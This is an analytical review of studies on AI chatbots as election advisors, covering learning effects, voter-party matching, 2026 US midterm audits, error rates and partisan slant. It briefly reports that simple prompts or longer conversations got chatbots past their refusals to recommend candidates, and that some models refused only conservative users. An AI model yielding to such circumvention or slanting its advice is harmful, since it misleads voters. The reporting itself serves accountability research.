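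Better quiz answers don't necessarily mean people learned more. Participants pasted quiz questions straight into BallotBot about 2,400 times, roughly a third of their messages. Someone can do that, click the matching answer and remember nothing. About 80% of participants came back a week later for a similar quiz without either source, and the two groups scored the same.

Forgetting may not matter much for filling in a ballot. A voter who completes a mail ballot at home can ask the chatbot about each measure as she reaches it, and she needs to remember the answer only until she marks her choice. Forgetting matters more if we also want citizens to follow what happens to the minimum wage afterwards and judge politicians by it.

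Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot users were about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. But they gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, so they had fewer chances to be overconfident, and the result doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

The evidence on engagement is mixed. Before the quiz, participants wrote down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote, and later they could look for those answers without being paid. BallotBot users spent 80% longer looking but were no more likely to find an answer. They may have been more curious, or searching with the chatbot may have been slower. The share who opened information about another measure is a clearer sign of curiosity, though it rose only from 7% to 12%. Over the following week, about the same share of each group went back to their source.

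To measure how burdensome learning felt, the researchers asked people what payment they would want for answering one more question, under rules that gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The average was about 45 cents, and BallotBot did not change it overall. Among people who had seen their quiz score, BallotBot lowered the amount only for those who had known little about the measure, by 6 cents, and those without a college education, by 12 cents. The second group had only 123 people, so its result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a chatbot makes learning feel easier mainly to people who would struggle with the guide, once they have seen that the chatbot works for them.

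The researchers also asked people to explain their voting intentions in writing and had GPT-4 grade the reasoning. The two groups' explanations were equally good. But BallotBot users who went back to the chatbot during the week did better on the second quiz than those who didn't, and guide readers who went back to the guide wrote better explanations than those who didn't. Because people chose whether to go back, this only hints that a chatbot helps people find answers and a guide helps them build an argument. It is consistent with the worry of Alexander's critic that voters who let AI do the work stop weighing the issues themselves.

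People's own reports of learning are weaker evidence than quiz results. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot version of a VAA. Users mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterward, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But users who already liked AI or often used chatbots were more likely to report learning a lot, so some of the reported learning may reflect enthusiasm for the technology.

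### Better matches for German voters, on paper

A voter can know a great deal and still choose a party that disagrees with her. Atkinson and Saproza therefore directly tested congruence, meaning how closely a party's positions match the voter's. They used national survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. The answers covered each person's positions on three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy) and how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for.

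They then scored the parties with the congruence formula, using positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on issue scales. For each voter, they compared the party the person had voted for, the party Gemini recommended, and the party with the best score, which is the one a simple VAA would recommend.

For just over half of the voters, Gemini picked a party that matched them better than the one they had voted for. For just over a third, it picked the same party, and for about 12% it picked a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 points on the weighted scale, which is like moving about one and a half steps closer to one's party on an 11-point scale for an issue of the highest importance.

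Gemini chose the best-scoring party for 68% of voters. A spreadsheet using the scoring formula would have chosen it for all of them, so by this measure it would have given better advice. The case for Gemini has to be that it reaches people who would never use a voting advice application (VAA), as Atkinson and Saproza argue. VAA users tend to be young, well educated and interested in politics, while chatbots are built into apps that millions of people already have.

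The voters who need help most also had the most to gain. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the lowest level of political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% larger for the least educated than the most educated. This makes sense, because people who follow politics have usually already found a party that suits them. However, interest, education and the other factors in the analysis together explain only 9% of the variation in gains, so a voter's level of interest is a poor guide to how much she would benefit.

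There are several reasons not to read these results as a forecast of what Gemini would do for real voters:

- **Three issues leave out most of politics.** The largest gains went to people who had voted for Die Linke or BSW, two smaller parties that Gemini hardly ever recommended. Someone who chose BSW because it opposed sending weapons to Ukraine counts as badly matched if the party was far from her on taxes. Moving her to another party would count as a gain, but she might well see it as a loss.
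- **Gemini handled the voters in batches of 20.** This saved the researchers time, but the other 19 rows may have affected its answer for any one voter. Gemini also received exact numbers, so it never had to interpret a vague request.
- **The benchmark could be wrong too.** The experts' ratings date from the year before the election, and they are not the parties' own statements. When Gemini and the formula disagreed, Gemini may have misjudged a party, but it may also have had a different and reasonable view of what the party stood for.
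- **Nobody received the advice.** The survey took place after the election, and the gains assume that every voter would have asked Gemini and followed its answer.

The paper is also unclear about whether Gemini saw how people had voted. It states that Gemini worked from preferences and priorities alone, but it lists the party each person voted for among the columns kept in the data. If Gemini saw that column, some of its agreement with people's actual votes would mean little.

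When the researchers repeated the whole exercise, the parties' shares of recommendations were almost identical. The far-right AfD's share stayed at about one and a half times its share under the formula. But about one voter in seven got a recommendation for a different party the second time.

### Do voters follow the match?

Research on voting advice applications (VAAs) gives some idea of how far people act on such advice. For *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran an experiment with about 3,350 British voters before the 2024 general election. They sent half to WhoGetsMyVote, a VAA that asked for their views on 25 issues and ranked the parties by how closely they matched. The other half answered the same questions but saw no ranking. The researchers could therefore work out the best match for voters in both groups and compare those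 who had seen it with those who hadn't.

Right after using the VAA, people rated their top-ranked party 1.2 points closer to them on a 0-to-10 scale than the comparison group did. The difference fell to 0.6 after three days and 0.4 after the election, almost two weeks later. People remembered part of what they had learned about their match, whereas BallotBot's advantage on the quiz disappeared within a week. The tests were different, but it is probably easier to remember which party is closest than the details of a rent-control law.

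The VAA changed votes less than it changed beliefs. Straight after use, it raised the share who intended to vote for their top-ranked party by 3.7 percentage points. By election day, the effect on actual votes was 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, though it was 6.7 points among people who had been undecided. Britain's electoral system probably reduced the overall effect, because supporters of small parties often vote tactically for a larger one. When Germann and colleagues counted tactical voters by the party they said they preferred, the overall effect rose to 3 points.

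Most earlier experiments had found no effect on votes, which the researchers convincingly attribute to how the effect was measured. Those experiments usually measured whether people switched parties during the campaign. But good advice can persuade some voters to switch and some wavering voters to stay with their party, so the two effects can cancel out. When the researchers analysed their own data the same way, their effect disappeared too.

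These results suggest that AI advisors would change far fewer votes than the German figures might imply. Even if Gemini could find a better party for half of all voters, most of them would probably not switch to it. Voters also care about leaders, records in government and who can win, so they may have good reasons to turn down a match based on issues alone. A chatbot might persuade more people than a bar chart because it can answer objections, but that would need a separate test.

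An experiment at Stanford comes closest to such a test. *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, a summary from Stanford Impact Labs, reports that researchers built an AI voter guide on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia and tried it in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used whatever election sources they preferred, which is a more realistic comparison than a guide that few people read. People with the AI guide chose candidates closer to their policy preferences and reported less hostility towards the other party. The summary gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the improvement in matching was large enough to matter in an election. The experiment is still better evidence about real voters than the German simulation, because its participants used the tool themselves.

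### Do more people vote?

If some people stay home because working out whom to choose takes too long, quick advice should bring some of them to the polls. Voting advice applications (VAAs) have offered such advice for more than 20 years. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. The odds of reporting a vote were 1.87 times as high among VAA users as among non-users. If 75% of non-users reported voting, that would mean about 85% of users did.

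Much of this gap probably existed before anyone opened a VAA. People interested in politics are more likely to vote and to look for a voting quiz. Many have already decided to vote and only want help choosing. Researchers can adjust for age, education and stated interest, but they can't fully measure how determined someone is to vote.

Random assignment removes this problem, and the effect on turnout then mostly disappears. Germann and colleagues note that most earlier experiments could not reproduce the effects found in observational studies. One of these, *Do Online Voter Guides Empower Citizens?*, followed more than 1,000 Germans during the 2017 campaign after inviting a random group to use a VAA. It concludes that researchers should be cautious about the widespread belief that VAAs raise turnout.

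The older experiments could have missed a real effect because they usually only encouraged people to use a VAA, and many people ignored the encouragement or would have used one anyway. In a Swiss experiment that Germann and colleagues cite, 83% of the encouraged group used a VAA, but so did 69% of the others, so the encouragement changed the behaviour of only about 14 people in 100. If using a VAA raised those people's turnout by 5 points, turnout in the two groups would differ by only 0.7 points, which a small study would almost certainly miss.

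The British experiment largely avoided this problem because participants had to complete the VAA to finish the survey and get paid. Nearly everyone assigned to use the VAA did, and only about 17% of the comparison group used one on their own. Germann and colleagues still found no clear effect on turnout. People with little interest in politics said they were more likely to vote immediately after using the VAA, but this increase soon faded. A parallel experiment with about 29,000 visitors to the public version of the site found no effect on how likely people said they were to vote.

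*Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) studied the effects of Smartvote in Switzerland without relying on surveys. Smartvote reached different cantons in different years, so the paper compared changes in voting where it had arrived with changes where it had not. Turnout did not rise, but voters became more likely to split their ballots and to pick individual candidates over a party's list. No party seemed to benefit.

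There is much less evidence about chatbots. BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout among the roughly 900 participants who answered the questions after the election. Estimated turnout in the presidential race was 2.3 points lower with BallotBot, with a plausible range from about 6 points lower to 1 point higher. But 93% of the guide group said they had voted, so there was little room for improvement, and people who sign up for a survey about ballot measures are not the people most likely to stay home.

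Neither the Stanford experiment nor the British one shows that a chatbot got more people to vote. In Stanford's 2024 experiment, people with the AI guide were more inclined to vote, but *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes this as an effect on intentions, which can fade quickly, as they did in the British experiment.

Better advice alone may not raise turnout much. In the formula for the value of a vote, getting informed is only part of the burden of voting, and making information easier to get helps only people whom that part was keeping at home. It doesn't help people who can't get time off work or who think all the candidates are equally bad. Chatbots reach more people than VAAs do, but they still don't help people who aren't interested enough in the election to ask about it.

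The Stanford team plans a further trial with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant uses nonpartisan sources to answer questions about the voter's actual ballot. The trial will test whether the assistant gives people the knowledge they need to make informed choices, and how it compares with the other tools they use. The team also plans a parallel audit comparing VoteMate with leading general chatbots on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions they will answer. Stanford Impact Labs still describes both studies as plans and reports no results.

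## What did chatbots tell voters in the 2026 US midterms?

In most of these experiments, researchers gave people a chatbot and a task. In the weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Americans decided for themselves whether to ask a chatbot about their ballots. Estimates of how many did range from 8% of adults to 40%.

### How many people asked

The low estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18. The high estimate comes from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan civic group, and researchers from the Carter Center. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* reports that 40% of the Americans surveyed had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% two weeks earlier.

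The wording probably explains much of the gap. Pew asked whether people were using AI chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, the 40% had used "AI tools" to search for election information, a much wider category. Someone who read the AI summary at the top of a Google search could reasonably count that as using an AI tool but not as asking a chatbot. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the CITP Blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites a figure that 65% of Americans come across such summaries at least sometimes. Counting everyone who did at least one of several tasks also tends to give a higher total than asking one general question.

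Timing also matters, because Pew finished more than two weeks before election day and many people look at their ballot only at the end of the campaign. But even the earlier reading of 28% was more than three times Pew's figure, so a late increase is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Sampling may also play a part, since a survey that reaches too many keen internet users will overstate chatbot use. Pew guards against this by choosing its panel members at random and interviewing some of them by telephone. Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. It also reports that only 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit ended up answering, so Pew relies on weighting to make the sample representative. I would be wary of either number on its own, but Pew's is probably nearer to the share who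 knowingly asked a chatbot.

Results from other polls vary widely with the question asked. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that, in May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked about politics of every kind, at any time of year. In it, 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as 44% sometimes do.

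Among the people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for the election, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, but only 40% wanted suggestions for their vote. Since 8% of adults used chatbots for the election, about 3% of all adults wanted such suggestions. That is still millions of people, though the estimate is rough because only 427 respondents had used a chatbot for the election. Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older adults to have used one for the election (11% against 4%).

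### How often chatbots named a candidate

Researchers at Yale University studied people's conversations with chatbots, which can show more than surveys about what the chatbots said. The study had about 2,500 participants from 35 states with Senate races, according to *دراسة أميركية*, an article in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. All of them already used chatbots at least weekly. During October, they talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini about the election in their own words.

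Most people who asked a chatbot about the election wanted basic information, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. This is close to Pew's 40%, which makes sense because both figures describe this group rather than voters in general.

The chatbots were much more likely to recommend a candidate when users had shared their views. When users asked for a choice without giving any views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. The Yale team did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, so a chatbot that often recommended candidates could have been matching voters well or advising them carelessly.

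NPR followed one such conversation in West Virginia. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which told him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could research candidates using criteria he chose. He said he usually votes Republican, except for candidates aligned with Donald Trump's movement, and is on the left on immigration. ChatGPT laid out Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on immigration but found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. Chatbots often fill such gaps with guesses, but ChatGPT said that it had avoided assigning her standard Democratic positions without evidence, which is the right approach.

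But the Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright when asked for voting advice. From October 31 to November 3, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent a fixed set of questions through their own account and recorded the replies. It asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The researchers used two AI models from different companies to classify the answers. Of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice, the models classified 2 as outright recommendations.

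The difference between 79% and less than half a percent probably comes more from the conversations than from ChatGPT. In one of Princeton's questions, the user said the cost of living was their top priority and asked which Texas Senate candidate to choose. Like "better schools", that priority gives a chatbot little to match with a candidate's positions. The people in the Yale study who shared their views had often explained their positions on several issues, which a chatbot can compare with what the candidates say.

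But missing information can't be the whole explanation. In half of the Princeton answers, ChatGPT could use its memory of the user. ChatGPT's responses indicated that this memory included political conversations for 41% of participants, yet the chatbot still named a candidate only twice.

The length of the conversation probably also matters. The Princeton study recorded the reply to a single message, while people in the Yale study could answer the chatbot's questions, add details and ask again. NPR's reporters tested five chatbots with invented voters and found that the chatbots often dropped their initial refusals as the conversation went on. An audit that stops after one reply counts these cases as refusals, even if a real voter would have received a recommendation soon afterwards.

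A stricter definition of "recommendation" is a less likely explanation, because in a repeat of the audit Princeton's researchers counted even a reply as mild as calling one candidate "the closest match to your priorities". How people accessed the chatbot could matter more. Princeton used the ordinary ChatGPT product, with whatever election instructions OpenAI had given it. If the Yale conversations ran on a research platform instead, some of those instructions may have been missing.

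Both results can therefore be accurate. A voter who asked ChatGPT one question in the last days of the campaign would usually have received a comparison of the candidates but no recommendation. Recommendations were much more likely for voters who described their politics at length and kept asking. The single-question figure is a poor guide to the experience of voters like Johnson, who spend an evening on their ballots.

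### What changed after election day

The Princeton team repeated the audit from November 11 to 14 with 167 users in the same states. They put the questions in the past tense where that made sense, so users now asked whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%. When one user asked about corporate corruption in Texas, ChatGPT named the Democrat, James Talarico, and added a table of only his positions. Most of the 34 recommendations favoured Democrats. ChatGPT made 17 of them with memory on and 17 with memory off.

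This increase has two plausible explanations. OpenAI may have had special rules that lapsed after the vote, or ChatGPT may treat a question about a past election as less sensitive. The audit can't separate these explanations because both effects would have begun at the same time. Asking past-tense questions before an election, or asking about the next election straight after one, would help to tell them apart.

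For the midterms, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. Before the vote, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. The average length of those answers also fell from 506 words to 377. The researchers don't claim that losing this source caused the recommendations. The same special treatment of election questions could have produced both the earlier citations and the earlier restraint.

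The change came too late to affect votes in November. But it shows that ChatGPT could match candidates to even a single stated priority, so its earlier silence was probably due to policy rather than inability. The rate also stayed far below Yale's 79%, which supports the view that the type of conversation matters more than the date.

### How often the facts were wrong

A voter who never asks for a recommendation can still be misled about a candidate or a deadline. Several groups checked chatbots' answers for errors, and their results differ widely:

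| Group | What it counted | Share of answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Outdated or inaccurate information, in answers about how to vote | 13.9% | NPR |
| Innovating for the Public Good | A clear factual error, in answers to all questions | 5.1% | NPR |
| Innovating for the Public Good | A clear error or a misleading claim, in answers to all questions | 10.9% | NPR |
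| Brennan Center for Justice | At least one factual error | 32.5% | MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Almost 40% | AFP |

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots on questions voters might ask. Its researchers judged that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. When they asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. This is more harmful than giving deadlines that are too early, because a voter who relies on them may register too late to vote.

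Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Because the rates vary this much, an average across seven chatbots is a poor guide to the one a voter uses.

Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked the chatbots about common election conspiracy theories, such as the claim that voting machines were rigged. The chatbots refused to endorse the theories, even when the researchers kept pressing them. A chatbot could still count as wrong because of a mistaken detail, even if it answered the main question correctly. The researchers recorded citation problems separately and found them in 34.7% of answers.

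The number of answers with "at least one error" also rises as answers get longer. Suppose each factual statement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. An answer with 5 statements then has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 40 has about a 33% chance, although the chatbot is equally reliable in both. ChatGPT's answers in Princeton's pre-election audit averaged 731 words, long enough for dozens of statements. This measure also counts an answer with one wrong date the same as an answer with six invented policies, so voters can use it to estimate how often an answer will contain a mistake, but not how much of the answer will be wrong.

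Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found more errors on voting procedures than on candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave election day as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, when the deadline was a week earlier. Yet in the National Conference on Citizenship's survey, more people trusted AI tools on when, where and how to vote (40%) than had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in them to be neutral about candidates (about 22%). Voting procedures are also easier to check on an official website.

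Chatbots also made errors about candidates. When asked why voters should elect Representative Don Davis of North Carolina, Claude said he had been a school superintendent, but that was a different person. Forum AI also found hundreds of cases in which chatbots attributed words to people who had not said them.

The language of a question can also affect how well chatbots answer it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) examined 2,400 questions and answers from six models, covering ten states, and assessed accuracy, sources and whether the information was current in both English and Spanish. MundoNow reports an average performance gap of 16% between the two languages on some general questions, and presents it as a warning to Hispanic voters. The gap doesn't mean that 16% of the Spanish answers were wrong.

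Chatbot answers can also fail voters in ways that an audit counting only false statements would miss. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers nearly 1,000 answers from the autumn of 2025 and the following winter. It reports that the AI platforms sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

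### The app and the model behind it

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to how Innovating for the Public Good had run its tests. The researchers did part of the work through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. The researchers replied that they had separately checked Claude's API answers against those from its website and found them comparable.

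The objection is reasonable in principle. A consumer app adds the company's standing instructions, its own search tools and sometimes special sources, as OpenAI did with Democracy Works. It may also use memory of past chats, and even with memory off it often has access to the user's name and approximate location. Location could change an answer about deadlines, which differ by state. The reply answers the objection for Claude if the comparison covered enough of the same questions, but the study was internal. Publishing the paired answers would let Anthropic and everyone else check it.

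The difference between app and API is clearer for recommendations. OpenAI raised a similar objection to a study that used APIs to force models to pick candidates. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same direct request, though the researcher replied that simple prompts could get past those refusals. Rates measured through an API therefore shouldn't be taken as what users see by default, but users who are refused once in the app may still get a recommendation after a few more messages.

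Researchers still use APIs because they can easily send thousands of identical questions and others can repeat the test. Working through real accounts is slower and depends on volunteers. Princeton's 160 participants had agreed to install an extension, and they asked ChatGPT about prominent Senate races in five states. The answers they received are good evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in that setting, including its slight tilt towards the user's own party when memory was on, but much weaker evidence of how Claude would answer questions about a school board race.

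Even the same app can give a different answer a few days later. In late October, the monitoring group NewsGuard found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated an unfounded allegation of sexual misconduct against Talarico that bore the marks of a Russian disinformation campaign. AFP tested the tools after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, and the tools cited the fact-checks. Google and Microsoft both said their systems had updated as better reporting appeared, but some Texans may already have voted by then.

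## Is the advice politically slanted, and does slanted advice change votes?

Advice is slanted if it systematically favours one party or side, even if every sentence in it is accurate. A chatbot that recommends Democrats to 70% of the people who ask may be slanted, or 70% of those people may hold views closer to the Democrats'. To tell which, researchers need a baseline for what an unslanted advisor would have answered.

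The baseline depends on where the slant might come from. A model may have picked up a preference in training, or its web search may have returned one-sided sources. It may favour whichever parties get the most attention, whether they are on the left or the right. It may also lean towards the user's own views. This can come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user, or from personalisation, which adapts answers to what the system remembers or infers about the user.

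| Possible source of the slant | A suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| The model's own preferences | The same model's answers with web search off and the parties' roles swapped |
| The pages it finds | The same question answered from a different set of pages |
| The fame of a party or candidate | A published matching rule applied to the same voter's views |
| The user | The same question asked without memory or any hint of the user's politics |

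A chatbot can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. If it recommends a famous left-wing party and a famous right-wing party equally often, it has no overall lean left or right, but it still treats every smaller party unfairly.

### One model's Republicans, another's Democrats

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models about nearly 500 midterm races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races.

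The question included nothing about the voter, so the answers can't be judged on how well they matched a voter to a candidate. An even split between the parties isn't an obvious baseline either, because one party may have had better candidates in more places. But the models can't both have been judging candidates impartially if they disagreed in nine races out of ten. Each seems to have treated party as nearly decisive, though Grok made exceptions and was more likely to pick a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

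OpenAI objected that a forced choice through an API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which is a good reason not to treat the 97% as a measure of the answers voters got. But a refusal in the app doesn't remove the underlying preference. Parikh said that once he got past the apps' refusals, the picks largely matched his earlier results. He also expects the preference to affect conversations in which nobody asks for a recommendation, such as when a voter asks which candidate has the stronger position on an issue.

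The models' searches suggest how that could happen. GPT more often looked up healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican, while Grok was more likely to search for both. So a voter who asked for a neutral comparison could get one made up of accurate facts about the issues one party prefers to campaign on.

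The models also cited different sources. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search off to separate the models' preferences from the influence of their sources. GPT still chose Democrats in 24, picked one Republican and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. GPT's preference therefore seems to come mostly from training, while Grok's Republican lean depended on what it searched for and found. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 30 races.

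The explanation for Grok is less certain because every API request to it carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. These may have been harmless technical instructions, or they may have told the model how to search. Grok's maker did not comment before publication.

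A Washington Post test got different results from Grok. According to Digital Trends, a technology news site, the test asked chatbots for short answers to questions on subjects such as campaign finance, policing and taxes. Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots, but it still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. The tests may have used different versions of Grok. They also involved different tasks, and a chatbot's slant when answering a question about policing is a poor guide to its slant when told to name a candidate in a Senate race.

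Refusals can also be slanted. In the AI Voting Advice Project's test of 12 models, Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party in only 10 of its 120 replies, each time the Democrats. It refused every conservative user, including those who described their politics as plainly as the liberals did. Ten replies are too few to say much about Gemini, but they show why an audit should count refusals separately for each side.

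### The parties everyone has heard of

American races are usually between two parties, so slanted advice there looks like a preference for the left or the right. In elections with many parties, advice can also favor a particular party rather than the left or right as a whole. In the German test by Atkinson and Saproza, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the congruence formula recommended it to 19%. About 15% of the voters said they had voted for it.

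The fair comparison is between 29% and 19%, because Gemini and the formula used the same three issues. The 15% can't serve as the baseline, because people have many reasons not to vote for the party closest to them on those issues, and some may not admit to voting for the AfD.

Gemini usually placed voters on the correct side of politics but chose the wrong party there. Most of its extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the voters whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. It recommended Die Linke to under 2% of people, compared with 5% for the formula.

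Atkinson and Saproza suggest several explanations. The AfD gets a lot of attention from the press and scholars, so it may appear more often in the training data than smaller parties. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. Or it may favour parties that take strong positions over parties whose positions are close to the voter's. This last explanation fits the AfD but not the left, where Gemini moved voters away from the more radical party and towards the SPD. The attention each party receives would explain both shifts, though nobody has tested this directly.

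The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found a similar pattern before the parliamentary election of October 2025 (*AP warns*, 2025). It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared the results with those of two VAAs, StemWijzer and Kieskompas (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025).

In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot chose one of these two parties more than 80% of the time. Each of the 15 parties then in parliament had the same number of profiles, so the two together would have received about 13% of the recommendations if the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party.

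Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. This is the test's strongest finding because it doesn't depend on how popular a party is or how many profiles it should have won.

According to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the right-wing PVV got 30% of the recommendations and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA got 25%. That split is close to balanced, so a test that only compared left with right would not have detected the concentration on two parties. The regulator's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, thinks a chatbot picks the party that seems a safe choice for a given end of the spectrum and has trouble distinguishing parties with similar programmes. That explanation doesn't fit well with how surprisingly often the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing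 party with much less media coverage.

Danish researchers have shown that a model's political leaning doesn't reliably predict its advice. They had several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, answer the statements in a Danish candidate test. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the models were at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

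The researchers then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models to recommend parties. The far-left Red-Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance did disproportionately well. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The models' slight lean to the left would not have led a voter to expect Liberal Alliance to benefit.

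### What the chatbot can read

A party can also gain because its pages are easy for a chatbot to find. The best evidence comes from a study of Japan's 2026 lower-house election, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026). Miyazaki and Hall gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models that could search the web. The profiles varied the voter's gender, region and type of area, and most stated a position on one campaign issue.

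A voter's stated position affected the recommendation far more than anything else in the profile. For example, opposing an amendment to the constitution raised the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Gender changed the chance that a model would recommend the governing Liberal Democrats by at most 7 points.

The models seldom recommended Reiwa or the Social Democrats, although both parties held positions as left-wing as the Communists' on the constitution, nuclear power and other issues. Matching left-wing voters with a left-wing party therefore doesn't fully explain why the models chose the Communists. When the researchers asked for recommendations without giving any political views, four of the five models recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time, so those four had no general preference for the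 party.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the result to which pages the models could read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper on a fully open website, while major Japanese news organisations block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. The party's site was among the most-cited sources. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, and the models often classified the party's newspaper as independent journalism.

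This explanation is convincing but not proven. The researchers recorded which pages the models cited, but they didn't test the cause directly by giving the same model two different sets of pages. They also compared two versions of Grok, one of which could search X as well. That version recommended the Communists 1.0 percentage point less often and Reiwa 1.9 points more often. Search sources can change the advice, though this change was much smaller than the effect of the voter's views.

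Political campaigns now have good reason to open their websites to chatbots, although the Japanese study doesn't suggest that the party opened its site for that purpose. After California's June primary, the Higher Ground Institute held a closed-door meeting of investors, funders, campaign practitioners, strategists from the top races and people who monitor what chatbots tell voters. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes meaningful numbers of voters using chatbots to fill out their ballots.

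Writing for chatbots is much like trying to rank higher in search results. A campaign lists the questions voters are likely to ask, puts them to several chatbots many times, and records which candidates the answers mention and which pages they cite. It can then publish pages that answer those questions in short, plain sentences that a model can easily find and repeat. It can also let crawlers read its site, fill in questionnaires for voter guides that chatbots often cite, and correct outdated pages about the candidate. The campaign can ask the same questions again to see whether the answers have changed.

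This material may be more useful on other sites than on a campaign's own. Evertune, a company that tracks how chatbots describe brands, found that they relied on news outlets far more for election questions than for other subjects. Sites that campaigns neither own nor pay for made up about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on the midterms. Evertune sells services in this field, so it benefits if campaigns worry about this. But if the figure is roughly right, a campaign gains more from an interview in a local paper than from another page on its own site, at least in races that reporters cover.

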